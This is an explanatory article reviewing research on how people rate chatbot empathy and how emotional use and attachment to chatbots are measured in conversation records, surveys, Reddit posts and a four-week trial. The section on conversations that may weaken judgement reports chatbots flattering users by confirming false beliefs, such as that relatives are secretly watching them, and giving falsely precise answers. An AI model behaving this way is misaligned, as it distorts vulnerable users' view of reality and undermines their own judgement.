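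Suppose the hospital's chatbot B, which gets 60 of 200 questions wrong, becomes warmer and its error rate rises by 7.43 percentage points, so that it gets about 75 wrong. If patients accepted half of its wrong answers both before and after the change, the number they accepted would rise from 30 to about 37. If warmth also doubled the odds of accepting a wrong answer, as Yazan and colleagues' model suggests, they would accept about 50. This estimate combines results from different models and questions, and neither experiment measured both effects, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

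## When do people take a chatbot's reply as empathy?

A person who is upset may want to feel understood as well as informed. Ruth, after several bad nights, may get more from "That sounds exhausting" than from the advice about lisinopril. Only she can say whether she takes those words as empathy, and her answer will depend on how the researcher defines empathy. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

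### Turning empathy into a score

Many researchers divide empathy into three parts. Cognitive empathy is recognising what a person feels, and affective empathy, which some researchers call emotional empathy, is sharing that feeling. Kadambi and colleagues varied these two. The third part, motivational empathy, is caring about the person's wellbeing and wanting to help. A doctor can see that a patient is frightened, and want to help, without feeling any fear.

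Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked readers of a piece of advice to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with one statement for each part of empathy. The cognitive statement was that the author seemed to detect the other person's emotional state. The emotional one was that the author seemed to experience similar "emotions or situations", and the motivational one was that the author seemed motivated to engage empathetically. All three are about how the author seems, so a program with no feelings can score 5 on each. The emotional statement is also loose because it includes similar situations, so a writer who mentions their own divorce might score well on it while sounding quite cold.

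Other scales also measure how the reply made the reader feel. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) averaged three ratings of the reply (empathetic, compassionate, caring) into an "Empathy" score and three ratings of the reader's own state (comforted, cared for, validated) into a "Feeling Heard" score. Neither score separates understanding from shared feeling. The difference between AI and human replies was almost the same on both scores in every study that used them, so both may largely reflect how much people liked the reply.

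### Recipients and onlookers

Some researchers collect ratings from the person who sought support. Others ask onlookers, who read a stranger's problem and then judge the reply. Onlookers are convenient because many of them can rate the same reply.

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, had 556 onlookers compare replies to short accounts of good and bad experiences. The onlookers rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate than those of people the researchers had picked for writing well, and then as more compassionate than those of crisis-line volunteers, even when they knew which replies came from the AI. But the volunteers were trained to help callers by telephone, and they couldn't use their voice or listen when replying with a written paragraph.

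In an earlier medical study that Wenger and colleagues describe, health professionals preferred an AI's answers to doctors' answers in 78.6% of 585 cases and judged them more empathetic. The patients who had asked the questions did not rate the answers. An onlooker can recognise the sort of thing a kind person would write without knowing, as the patient does, whether it fits the patient's problem, including anything left out of the message.

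Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, points out that claims that AI is better at empathy are based on short emotional passages and third-party raters. That is a fair criticism of much of the evidence, though several teams have since collected ratings from recipients too.

### Separating the words from the label

A reader's score may depend on the words of a reply and on who the reader thinks wrote them. To separate the two effects, researchers collect replies from people and from an AI, then tell some readers the true source and others the wrong one, which gives four combinations of source and label. The effect of the true source is the average difference in score between AI-written and human-written replies, whatever their labels. The *label effect* is the average difference in score between replies presented as human and replies presented as AI, whoever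 wrote them.

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) used this design with people who received the replies themselves. Participants described a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from another person or from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The AI's replies made them feel more heard, but they felt less heard when they believed that a reply came from an AI. The label cancelled the advantage of the wording, since, according to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, correctly labelled AI and human replies made people feel equally heard in that experiment.

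Festor and colleagues used the same design with onlookers, who read advice given to a friend facing a break-up. The table gives mean ratings from their first experiment, which had 641 participants. It leaves out a group that saw no label.

| Part of empathy | Human-written, labelled human | Human-written, labelled AI | AI-written, labelled human | AI-written, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 3.58 | 3.54 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
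| Emotional | 3.46 | 3.31 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| Motivational | 3.96 | 3.86 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

Replies actually written by AI averaged 4.08 for cognitive empathy and those written by humans averaged 3.56, a difference of 0.52 points. The label made a difference of only 0.12 points, with replies labelled human averaging 3.88 and those labelled AI averaging 3.76. AI replies also scored higher on motivational empathy. They did not differ significantly from human replies on emotional empathy, although the researchers had chosen AI replies generated with instructions to sound human.

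### When people think a human wrote it

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people respond differently to a reply when they think a human wrote it. Across nine studies with 6,282 people, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some recipients that a human had written theirs. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while another participant or an AI supposedly wrote an answer. Those who believed a human had written the reply rated it as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The effect persisted across different language models and reply lengths.

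Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with 272 people and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. People rated replies labelled as human more empathic than replies labelled as AI, by 0.47 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.34 in the original. The average ratings out of 10 were 9.15 with the human label and 8.46 with the AI label in Zhao's statistical output, but 8.94 and 8.03 in Zhao's summary. On either set of figures, people who thought the reply came from a machine still found it very empathic.

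Whether a reply is labelled as human or AI affects people's ratings more for some kinds of reply than others. In one of Rubin and colleagues' studies, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the AI wrote replies that each emphasised one part of empathy. People rated the cognitive replies almost the same whichever label they saw, but rated the affective and motivational ones higher when they thought a human had written them. People seem fairly willing to believe that a program has understood them, but less willing to believe that it shares their feelings or cares.

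Festor and colleagues present their results as a challenge to this research because they found no significant label effect in their first experiment, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Every mean in the table is 0.04 to 0.20 points lower under the AI label. The same people gave all three ratings, however, so these differences are not independent evidence of an effect. The researchers also used a stricter significance threshold than usual (p < 0.01), and 288 of the 931 people they recruited could not correctly recall their instructions, including what they had been told about the author.

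In their second experiment, with 500 people, they repeated the label on every page. This time the AI label significantly lowered ratings of emotional empathy and overall quality. Its effects on cognitive and motivational empathy were not significant at the strict threshold, but would have been at the usual 0.05. Their participants were also judging advice to somebody else. People may care more about who is answering when the problem is their own, but no one has tested this directly.

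In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found that people rated medical advice as less empathic when it was labelled "AI" than when it was labelled "human". The label "human + AI" lowered ratings by about as much, so a hospital could not avoid this effect by having staff work with the chatbot and telling patients so.

### A pattern that readers like

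If an AI label lowers a reply's empathy score, something in the wording must be raising it. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) examines the wording of replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Three language models answered each post, and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote a total of 290 replies. Then 500 outside raters, who did not know who had written each reply, scored the replies for empathy from 1 to 5. The human replies averaged 3.71, compared with 4.14 for Llama 3.1, 4.18 for GPT-4 Turbo and 4.20 for Qwen2.5.

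Length can't explain this result, although longer replies often get higher ratings. The human replies averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's and more than the other two models'.

The researchers sorted the content of the replies into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, giving advice or disclosing a similar experience. They gave each tactic a letter, so that a reply became a string of letters, and searched for patterns that many strings shared. The shortest pattern they report is

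X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

X stands for an expression of the writer's own emotion, P for paraphrase, V for validation, E for encouragement about the person's abilities, A for advice and I for information. A question mark means an item is optional, and a plus sign means one or more of the tactics in the brackets, in any order. The lisinopril reply fits the pattern as PIA, because "That sounds exhausting" reflects the person's feeling back (P), the sentence about side effects is information (I), and the rest is advice (A).

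Longer versions of the pattern add more rounds of reassurance and advice. The longest fitted 83 to 90% of the models' replies and accounted for 85 to 92% of the tactics in those replies. It fitted 40% of the human replies. The researchers then tested it on replies to 1,000 new posts, using three later models and popular Reddit comments. It fitted 60 to 83% of the models' replies but only 6.4% of the comments. Of the commenters, 68.2% disclosed a similar experience of their own. In the first set, 17.2% of the human replies did so and none of the models' did.

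Gueorguieva and colleagues set out to describe the pattern, not to find the most effective way to comfort someone, so we can't conclude from their work that the pattern causes the high ratings. They also asked the human writers to answer as a close friend would and the models to answer as a peer supporter, which could explain some of the difference in style. The models' habits also vary between studies. Yin and colleagues' onlookers credited Bing Chat with avoiding too many practical suggestions, whereas all three models in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study gave advice in about nine out of ten replies or more.

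### How large is the AI's lead?

Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) reviewed this research in *AI-Generated Empathy* and found what they call "two dueling effects and a paradox". The two effects are that people prefer the AI's wording but like a reply less when it is labelled as AI. For the wording, they combined 19 results, all favouring AI, into a single estimate of 0.54, a figure that Gueorguieva and colleagues report (Ong belongs to both teams).

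The estimate is a Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, with a small correction for sample size. If ratings follow a bell curve, 0.54 means a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time. The figure is plausible, since Gueorguieva and colleagues' own three models had leads of 0.37 to 0.45, and Festor and colleagues found a lead of 0.50 for cognitive empathy in their first experiment.

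The human score is an average over whichever people the researchers recruited to write, so AI's lead depends on who those people were. Wenger and colleagues' studies suggest how much. When undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, AI replies scored more than 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. When crisis responders and online participants chosen for their empathy wrote them, the lead was 0.18 points. The stories and the AI replies also changed between those studies, so the change of writers may not explain all of the drop.

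### Choosing a human anyway

Ong and colleagues describe a paradox in which people sometimes rate AI's empathy higher than humans' but still prefer empathy from humans. In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers decided whose reply each person would read, but Wenger and colleagues let people choose.

In their first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit a father who had just died. For each situation, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and read a reply that actually came from that source. In the fourth, 148 people each described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each, knowing they would later receive real replies to two of them. The table gives AI's lead in empathy ratings on the seven-point scale. The first study used a broader average of six ratings.

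| Study | People | Who wrote the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | Crisis responders and selected online participants | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

In all four studies, people chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher. The preference for the human was mild and varied from person to person. In the first and fourth studies, about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time.

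People rate a reply after reading it, but they choose a source before reading anything, so their choice can depend on things that aren't in the text, such as whether anybody will spend time on their trouble. Suppose the hospital's website offers upset patients a message from a nurse or a chatbot. The chatbot could get higher ratings in every comparison even if most of these patients wouldn't choose it, and the hospital couldn't detect this with a test that hid the source.

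The choices don't show that people want humans specifically for empathy. People also avoid AI advice on other matters, and Wenger and colleagues accept that a general aversion to AI could explain their results. Some participants may also have tried both decks out of curiosity, since they had 16 or 20 choices to make.

Letting people choose also makes the ratings harder to interpret. Participants rated only the replies they had asked for, so anyone who never picked the AI gave it no rating. In the fourth study, each person's AI and human replies were about different situations. People may have chosen the AI for situations they thought it would handle well, which would have inflated its ratings.

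The two options also arrived equally fast, which rarely happens outside a study. Rubin and colleagues offered people an immediate AI reply or a human one after a delay. The magazine Nautilus reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years for the human. Choosing a two-year wait is easy in an online study if the person doesn't badly need an answer, so the figure is better evidence of what people value than of what they would do in distress. Some participants chose to wait just to have a human read their story, without getting a reply, a preference that ratings of replies could not have revealed.

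Ruth may have no person to talk to at three in the morning. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no person is available.

### Is feeling heard enough?

Researchers who accept all these findings still disagree about how much they matter. Michael Inzlicht and Daryl Cameron, who co-wrote the choice studies, and their colleagues have argued that what matters is whether the recipient feels comforted, cared for and validated. A chatbot doesn't tire of listening, and people can reach it where human support is scarce or expensive. On this view, Ruth gains something real if she feels less alone, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the reply.

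Anat Perry, who led the research with Rubin, argues that a chatbot which tells people it shares their pain is "just faking it". Part of her argument is that a chatbot gives up nothing to offer sympathy. A friend who sits up with Ruth gives up sleep, which shows Ruth that she matters. The chatbot's sympathy doesn't show her that, even if its words are identical.

Wenger and colleagues tested part of this argument by asking people how much effort had gone into each reply. In their second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with 1.00 extra point of rated empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies. But participants thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. The question is slightly odd when asked about an AI, so they may have answered as if it were a person, or judged the text by its polish. If they meant their answers literally, the result counts against the idea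 that people notice that a machine's sympathy takes no effort, and supports the worry that the sympathy misleads them.

Thornton suggests that the AI's replies score well because a language model learns from a vast number of human attempts at comfort, so the clumsiness of individual attempts may average out. Similarly, when hundreds of people guess the weight of a cow, their average is usually closer than most single guesses because the errors cancel out. Thornton also compares empathic AI to a placebo and argues that even clear benefits might not justify using it.

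The comparison raises the question of whether the comfort depends on a false belief. Some of it evidently doesn't depend on mistaking the AI for a human, since Zhao's participants rated replies highly when they were labelled as AI-written. But a person can know that a program wrote the reply and still believe that the program was sorry for them. The usual scales can't detect that belief. Ruth could agree that a reply was "compassionate" because she thought the chatbot pitied her, or because the wording was kind. Researchers would have to ask her separately what she believes the chatbot felt, which is a question about anthropomorphism.

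The benefit also depends on the person's situation. At least 89% of the replies from each model that Gueorguieva and colleagues tested contained validation, across very different problems. Validation suits someone who is grieving, but for someone who is in the wrong in a quarrel, it can become the flattery that Cheng and colleagues found persuasive.

### What a developer can claim from a high score

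Suppose the hospital shows 500 onlookers unlabelled replies from chatbot B and from its own nurses, and B averages 4.2 out of 5 for empathy while the nurses average 3.7. B's developer could fairly say that readers who didn't know the source found B's written replies more empathic than those nurses' written replies. To claim that patients feel more understood by B, the developer would need ratings from patients who saw the label used in practice. To claim that patients prefer B, it would need to ask patients to choose between B and the nurses. Readers' ratings couldn't support the claim that B cares about patients, however many were collected, because that is a claim about the system itself.

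Even a fair comparison of single replies leaves out much of what people mean by support. A nurse who wrote a worse first message might have asked a question, listened to the answer and then said something better, whereas the models in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study seldom asked questions. The human writers were also mostly strangers to the people they answered, and a clumsy message from a sister might mean more than a graceful one from anyone else. Most of the items people rated in Wenger and colleagues' work were favourable, and the researchers acknowledge that people might have called the AI's replies "disturbing" as well as caring if asked.

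One reply can't show whether comfort lasts, whether a person comes to depend on it, or how repetitive a chatbot's replies are. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice the pattern in the models' replies after several conversations, but each onlooker in their study read only four to eight replies, some of them written by humans. If Ruth opens the same chatbot every time she can't sleep, she will read far more than that within a few weeks.

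## What do real conversations and longer trials add?

The company that runs a chatbot will probably have a record of what users typed and what the chatbot answered. This record shows ordinary use but leaves out the rest of users' lives. In a month-long trial, researchers can also ask participants about their lives, including how lonely they feel at the start and at the end. However, the researchers have to tell participants how to use the chatbot, and participants may not use it as they would have on their own.

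### How to review conversations

An interaction review begins with a random sample of everything users sent in some period. Reviewers could find bad conversations quickly through complaints, but they couldn't use complaints to estimate how common such conversations are. They also have to choose whether to sample messages or users. A random sample of messages will include many from someone who sends sixty a night and hardly any from someone who sends two a month. A random sample of users is equally likely to include either person.

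Data from real conversations can leave some people out. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. They excluded deleted conversations and users who gave their age as under 18, were not logged in, or had opted out of sharing messages for training. A conversation about personal troubles that the user later deleted would therefore not be in the data.

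Reviewers then remove personal details. In Chatterji and colleagues' study, one program stripped these from the messages, a language model sorted what was left into categories, and the researchers saw only the categories. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a tool called Clio to group similar conversations and summarize each group. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, explains that Clio discards groups with few conversations or users, and that a language model checks the remaining summaries for identifying details. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's own description of the tool, acknowledges that such details could still slip through if several safeguards fail together. Discarding small groups also means that researchers might miss an unusual form of attachment that appears only in a small group.

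The reviewers also need a *codebook*, a list of the things they are looking for (the codes), with definitions and examples. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude conversations, used codes with four levels, from none to severe. The table shows the upper three levels for codes related to misplaced authority and attachment.

| Code | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
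| Authority projection | Treats the AI as an authority in one field ("you're the expert on this") | Regularly ranks its judgement above their own ("you know better than me") | Submits to it as a sovereign or divine authority |
| Attachment | Enjoys a pleasant routine, with self-worth intact | Uses it in place of relationships ("you understand me better than anyone") | Ties their identity to it ("I don't know who I am without you") |
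| Reliance and dependency | Checks it habitually, or feels uneasy without it | Struggles to function without it, and is distressed when it is unavailable | Cannot function without it |

These codes apply to what people typed, which may differ from what they believed. Maya could type "you're the expert" sarcastically. Tom, who trusts the chatbot as he would a doctor, might read the reply about lisinopril and close the window without typing anything, leaving coders no sign that he had given the chatbot too much authority. Coders will therefore detect authority projection mainly in people who express it in what they type.

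### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders normally read the same conversations separately, because a code is useful only if more than one person can apply it. The simplest check is how often they agree, but for rare codes that figure overstates how consistent they are. Suppose the hospital has two people read 200 conversations with chatbot B and mark each one that shows authority projection.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
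|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 12 | 8 |
| First coder: no | 6 | 174 |

They agree on 186 of the 200, or 93%. But they would often have agreed even if they had marked conversations blindly, since both say "no" most of the time. The first coder says "yes" to 10% and the second to 9%, so by chance they would both say "yes" to 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.9% and both say "no" to 0.90 × 0.91 = 81.9%, which makes 82.8%. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their incident reports, is the share of the possible improvement on chance that the coders achieved:

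kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.93 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) ≈ 0.59

The lower figure is fairer because the coders agreed on only 12 of the 26 conversations that at least one of them marked. The hospital should have them discuss the other 14, clarify the definition, and then code a new batch, since coding the same 200 again would mostly test whether they remembered the discussion.

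Published agreement figures often aren't corrected for chance. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judged whether the chatbot's replies to users who were distressed or attached to it were desirable, and agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time. If they approved of half the replies, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they approved of 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair", but readers can't check that without knowing what share of replies the clinicians approved.

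### Letting a model do the coding

People can code a few hundred conversations by hand, but to code a few million, researchers put the codebook into instructions for a language model. For one of OpenAI's codes, the model checks whether the chatbot's message includes a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie". Chatterji and colleagues also gave their model up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear without context.

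Researchers then compare the model's labels with human ones on a smaller set, and the result depends on the standard they choose. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. On a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Nobody was allowed to read the messages that Chatterji and colleagues studied, so they tested their instructions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to share them. They had to assume that the results would carry over to private conversations.

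Researchers must also choose whether to count by conversation or by message. If a chatbot calls Ruth "sweetie" once in a conversation with forty replies, the rate is 100% by conversation but 2.5% by reply. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two papers on the same trial, one counting by conversation and the other by message, so their rates for the same code aren't comparable.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

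In OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, the researchers say they analysed "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". The number of conversations was much smaller. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the full paper, report about 36 million automated classifications of over 3 million conversations, or roughly 12 per conversation. The larger number therefore seems to count the decisions of the classifying program. (In the abstract of the paper's first version, Phang and colleagues gave the number of conversations as over 4 million, but the body of that version already had over 3 million.)

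The program had 25 codes. It first checked each whole conversation against five broad codes, such as loneliness and possible dependence. If one fitted, it checked related narrower codes, such as whether the user sought support or expressed affection. The researchers used only English conversations held through Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak with ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random group of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day.

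Most conversations showed no emotional signs. Even among about 6,000 power users, most people showed most of the signs rarely (for example, in under 1% of their conversations) or never. The tenth of users who showed a given sign most often showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide these people almost completely.

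The researchers also had survey answers from about 400 of the users whose conversations they had coded. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with signs of affection, support-seeking and treating the chatbot as human. This is useful evidence that the codes capture something users recognise. However, people chose whether to answer, so those who did may have been unusually keen on ChatGPT or unusually annoyed by it.

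Over three months, most power users' emotional use of the chatbot stayed level or fell, but it rose for a minority. We can't tell from the records why it rose. A user's conversations might become more emotional because the chatbot encourages it or because her marriage is ending, which she may never mention.

### How many people are attached?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company looked for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so the newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.15% came to 1.2 million people.

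That number is less reliable than it looks, because when a trait is rare, most of a classifier's mistakes are false flags. If 1,000 of a million users are truly attached, a classifier that finds 800 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others will flag 1,799 people, giving an estimate of 0.18%. More than half of the people flagged aren't attached. If the rate of false flags rises to two in 1,000, the estimate becomes 0.28%, even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

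OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and says later measurements may not be comparable as its definitions and tools change, but it gives no error rates for the estimate. The true share could be well below 0.15%, or above it if many attached people never say so in the chat. The figure also covers only a single week, so the share affected at some point during a year will be larger if different people are attached at different times.

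### Conversations that may weaken people's judgement

Sharma and colleagues looked beyond attachment for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, make moral judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. They call this situational disempowerment. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone values, they mainly measured the *potential* for it. By their definition, seeing a doctor has this potential too, because the doctor explains the illness and controls the prescription. Whether it harms the patient depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

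The researchers analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small, inexpensive model first removed those with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones. This step also removed just over 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any code. A larger model then rated the remaining conversations, described what the user and the chatbot had done, and grouped similar descriptions.

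Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The chatbot typically flattered users by confirming what they already believed, for example that relatives and colleagues were secretly watching them, or gave falsely precise answers about things nobody could know. It seldom invented falsehoods. In another group of conversations, people had the chatbot write romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

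The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 5% on health and wellness and under 1% on software development. Programming made up around 40% of the conversations, which lowered the overall rate. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality. A chatbot used less for programming would probably have more. On ChatGPT, only 4.2% of messages concern programming, according to Chatterji and colleagues.

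The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these are probably minimums, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice has little reason to go back and tell it. That is plausible, but at such low rates a few false positives could inflate the estimates, as they could for OpenAI's.

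People who showed authority projection, attachment, dependency or vulnerability had higher rates of disempowerment potential, and the rates mostly rose with severity. Some of that link may come from the method, since the same model rated both from the same transcript. A user's line such as "you know better than me" may have made the model more likely to rate the chatbot's reply as a problem.

Users who pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than of conversations in general. This finding from real use fits Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which participants preferred flattery. In the same feedback data, such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models around that time, but the people who press the buttons may also have changed, and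 the researchers do not claim to know the cause.

### Why Reddit gives a much higher figure

Most outsiders cannot access company records, so Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used public Reddit posts for *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*. They collected 137,154 posts that 89,346 users wrote on the site's ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. Software identified recurring themes without a preset list, and a language model marked which posts contained each theme.

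Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and posts about feeling attached to it, began to rise at about the time OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Only 364 posts were about both, out of 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about companionship. Complaints that the chatbot had recently got worse were more than twice as common in companionship posts as in posts in general, but less common than average in therapy posts. A company that lumped the two together as "emotional use" might not see which users an update would upset.

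In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the forum filled with complaints. Dai and colleagues found emotional engagement in at least 30.5% of them. They contrast this with OpenAI's figure for emotional use, which is 1.9% in Chatterji and colleagues' paper (Dai and colleagues give it as 1.9% in one place and 1.8% in another). The two percentages are shares of different things, so they don't contradict each other.

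| Figure | What the researchers counted | Out of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% (Chatterji and colleagues) | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | About 1.1 million sampled ChatGPT messages | May 2024 to June 2025 |
| 0.15% (OpenAI) | Users with possible signs of heightened attachment | Everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week | Estimate published in October 2025 |
| 30.5% (Dai and colleagues) | Complaints that involved emotional engagement | 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 on one forum | 7 to 14 August 2025 |

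Suppose 1,000 people send a chatbot 100,000 messages in a month. Fifty of them talk to it about their feelings, in conversations that total 1,900 messages. The company then replaces the model, and 12 of the fifty complain online, along with 28 of the other 950. These fifty people are 5% of users, and their emotional conversations contain 1.9% of messages, but they account for 30% of complaints because they are about eight times as likely to complain as the other users.

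The two studies also defined emotional use differently. Chatterji and colleagues put each message in one category, so if Ruth feels close to ChatGPT and asks it for a soup recipe, her message counts as cooking. Dai and colleagues counted 406 emotional complaints. Their ordinary labels for therapy and companionship covered 164 of these, or 12.3% of the 1,332. They added the other 242 on broader grounds, such as grief over lost conversations or criticism of limits on the chatbot's emotional responses. The broader count is reasonable for posts about losing a companion, but 12.3% is the better figure to compare with the usual rate of therapy and companionship posts.

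Dai and colleagues interpret the gap between 30.5% and OpenAI's figure as some evidence of how much emotional use matters to the people involved. The complaints support this for the people who wrote them, but can't show how many ChatGPT users feel the same way, because people post what seems new or upsetting, and Reddit's users are younger, more male and more educated than the population. Small samples are another limitation. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), another study of Reddit reactions to new models, had only 24 posts from before one release in its narrowest comparison, so one post could shift a percentage by about four points.

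Forum posts may be better as an early warning than as a measure of how common something is. Dai and colleagues designed a monitoring method, PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), that checks each day's posts for growth in chosen themes. Running an ordinary statistical test every day will eventually produce a false alarm by chance, so PuLSE uses tests that keep the overall probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long the monitoring continues. Applied to the old posts, it detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue. However, the researchers already knew the outcome when they designed PuLSE, so a fairer test will be whether it detects a change nobody expects.

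### A four-week trial

To find out whether a chatbot changes people, researchers need to decide who uses which version. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, the other half of the OpenAI and MIT project. They asked people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned people to nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice).

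The questionnaires covered loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being separated from it) and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use. The table gives some of the estimated differences at the end of the trial, on scales of 1 to 4 for loneliness and 1 to 5 for the other two measures shown. The researchers set the conditions in the first three rows, but participants chose how long to talk.

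| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice rather than text (assigned) | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice rather than text (assigned) | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal rather than open topics (assigned) | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day (chosen) | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

All of these are statistically significant, but the differences between assigned groups are tiny. Fang and colleagues also adjusted them for how long people used the chatbot each day, which the assignment itself had changed, so they aren't purely the results of random assignment. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen on the chatbot, while six minutes was about average with the engaging voice. Comparing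 the two at equal time may make text look worse simply because the people typing for that long were keener.

The clearest effect of the random assignment was on how long people talked. They talked longer to a chatbot with a voice, and longer still if the voice was expressive. They also spent more time on topics of their own choice (6.02 minutes a day) than on personal topics (5.12) or impersonal ones (4.92). If extra time does increase dependence, an engaging voice could do harm that the adjusted figures leave out.

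But the trial can't show that extra time increases dependence. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less often in contact with others, even after the researchers allowed for their scores earlier in the trial. Losing a job in the second week, for example, could have made a participant both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reported that the people with the worst outcomes "were simply those who used ChatGPT the most". That is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that heavy use caused the outcomes.

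The same caution applies to what participants thought of the chatbot. Those who trusted it more, or who felt that it shared their emotions, were more dependent on it at the end. Those who felt that it recognised and cared about their troubles reported more contact with other people. Most empathy ratings of single replies would combine these two impressions into one score and miss this difference. However, participants answered the questions about the chatbot at the end of the trial, so dependence may have led them to trust it and see feelings in it. Fang and colleagues treat these links as ideas for later experiments.

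On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and had slightly less contact with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. It also had few heavy users. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes of use a day, barely more than the required five, and nobody averaged more than 28. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to ChatGPT for hours, as some at the extreme end of OpenAI's records may do.

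Dropout was another problem. Phang and colleagues report that the researchers recruited 2,539 people, so fewer than four in ten finished. Those who stayed may have liked the chatbot more, or needed the $100 payment more. The nine groups ended up about the same size, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have left each one. The trial also took its starting scores for dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so it would have missed any effect that appeared within days.

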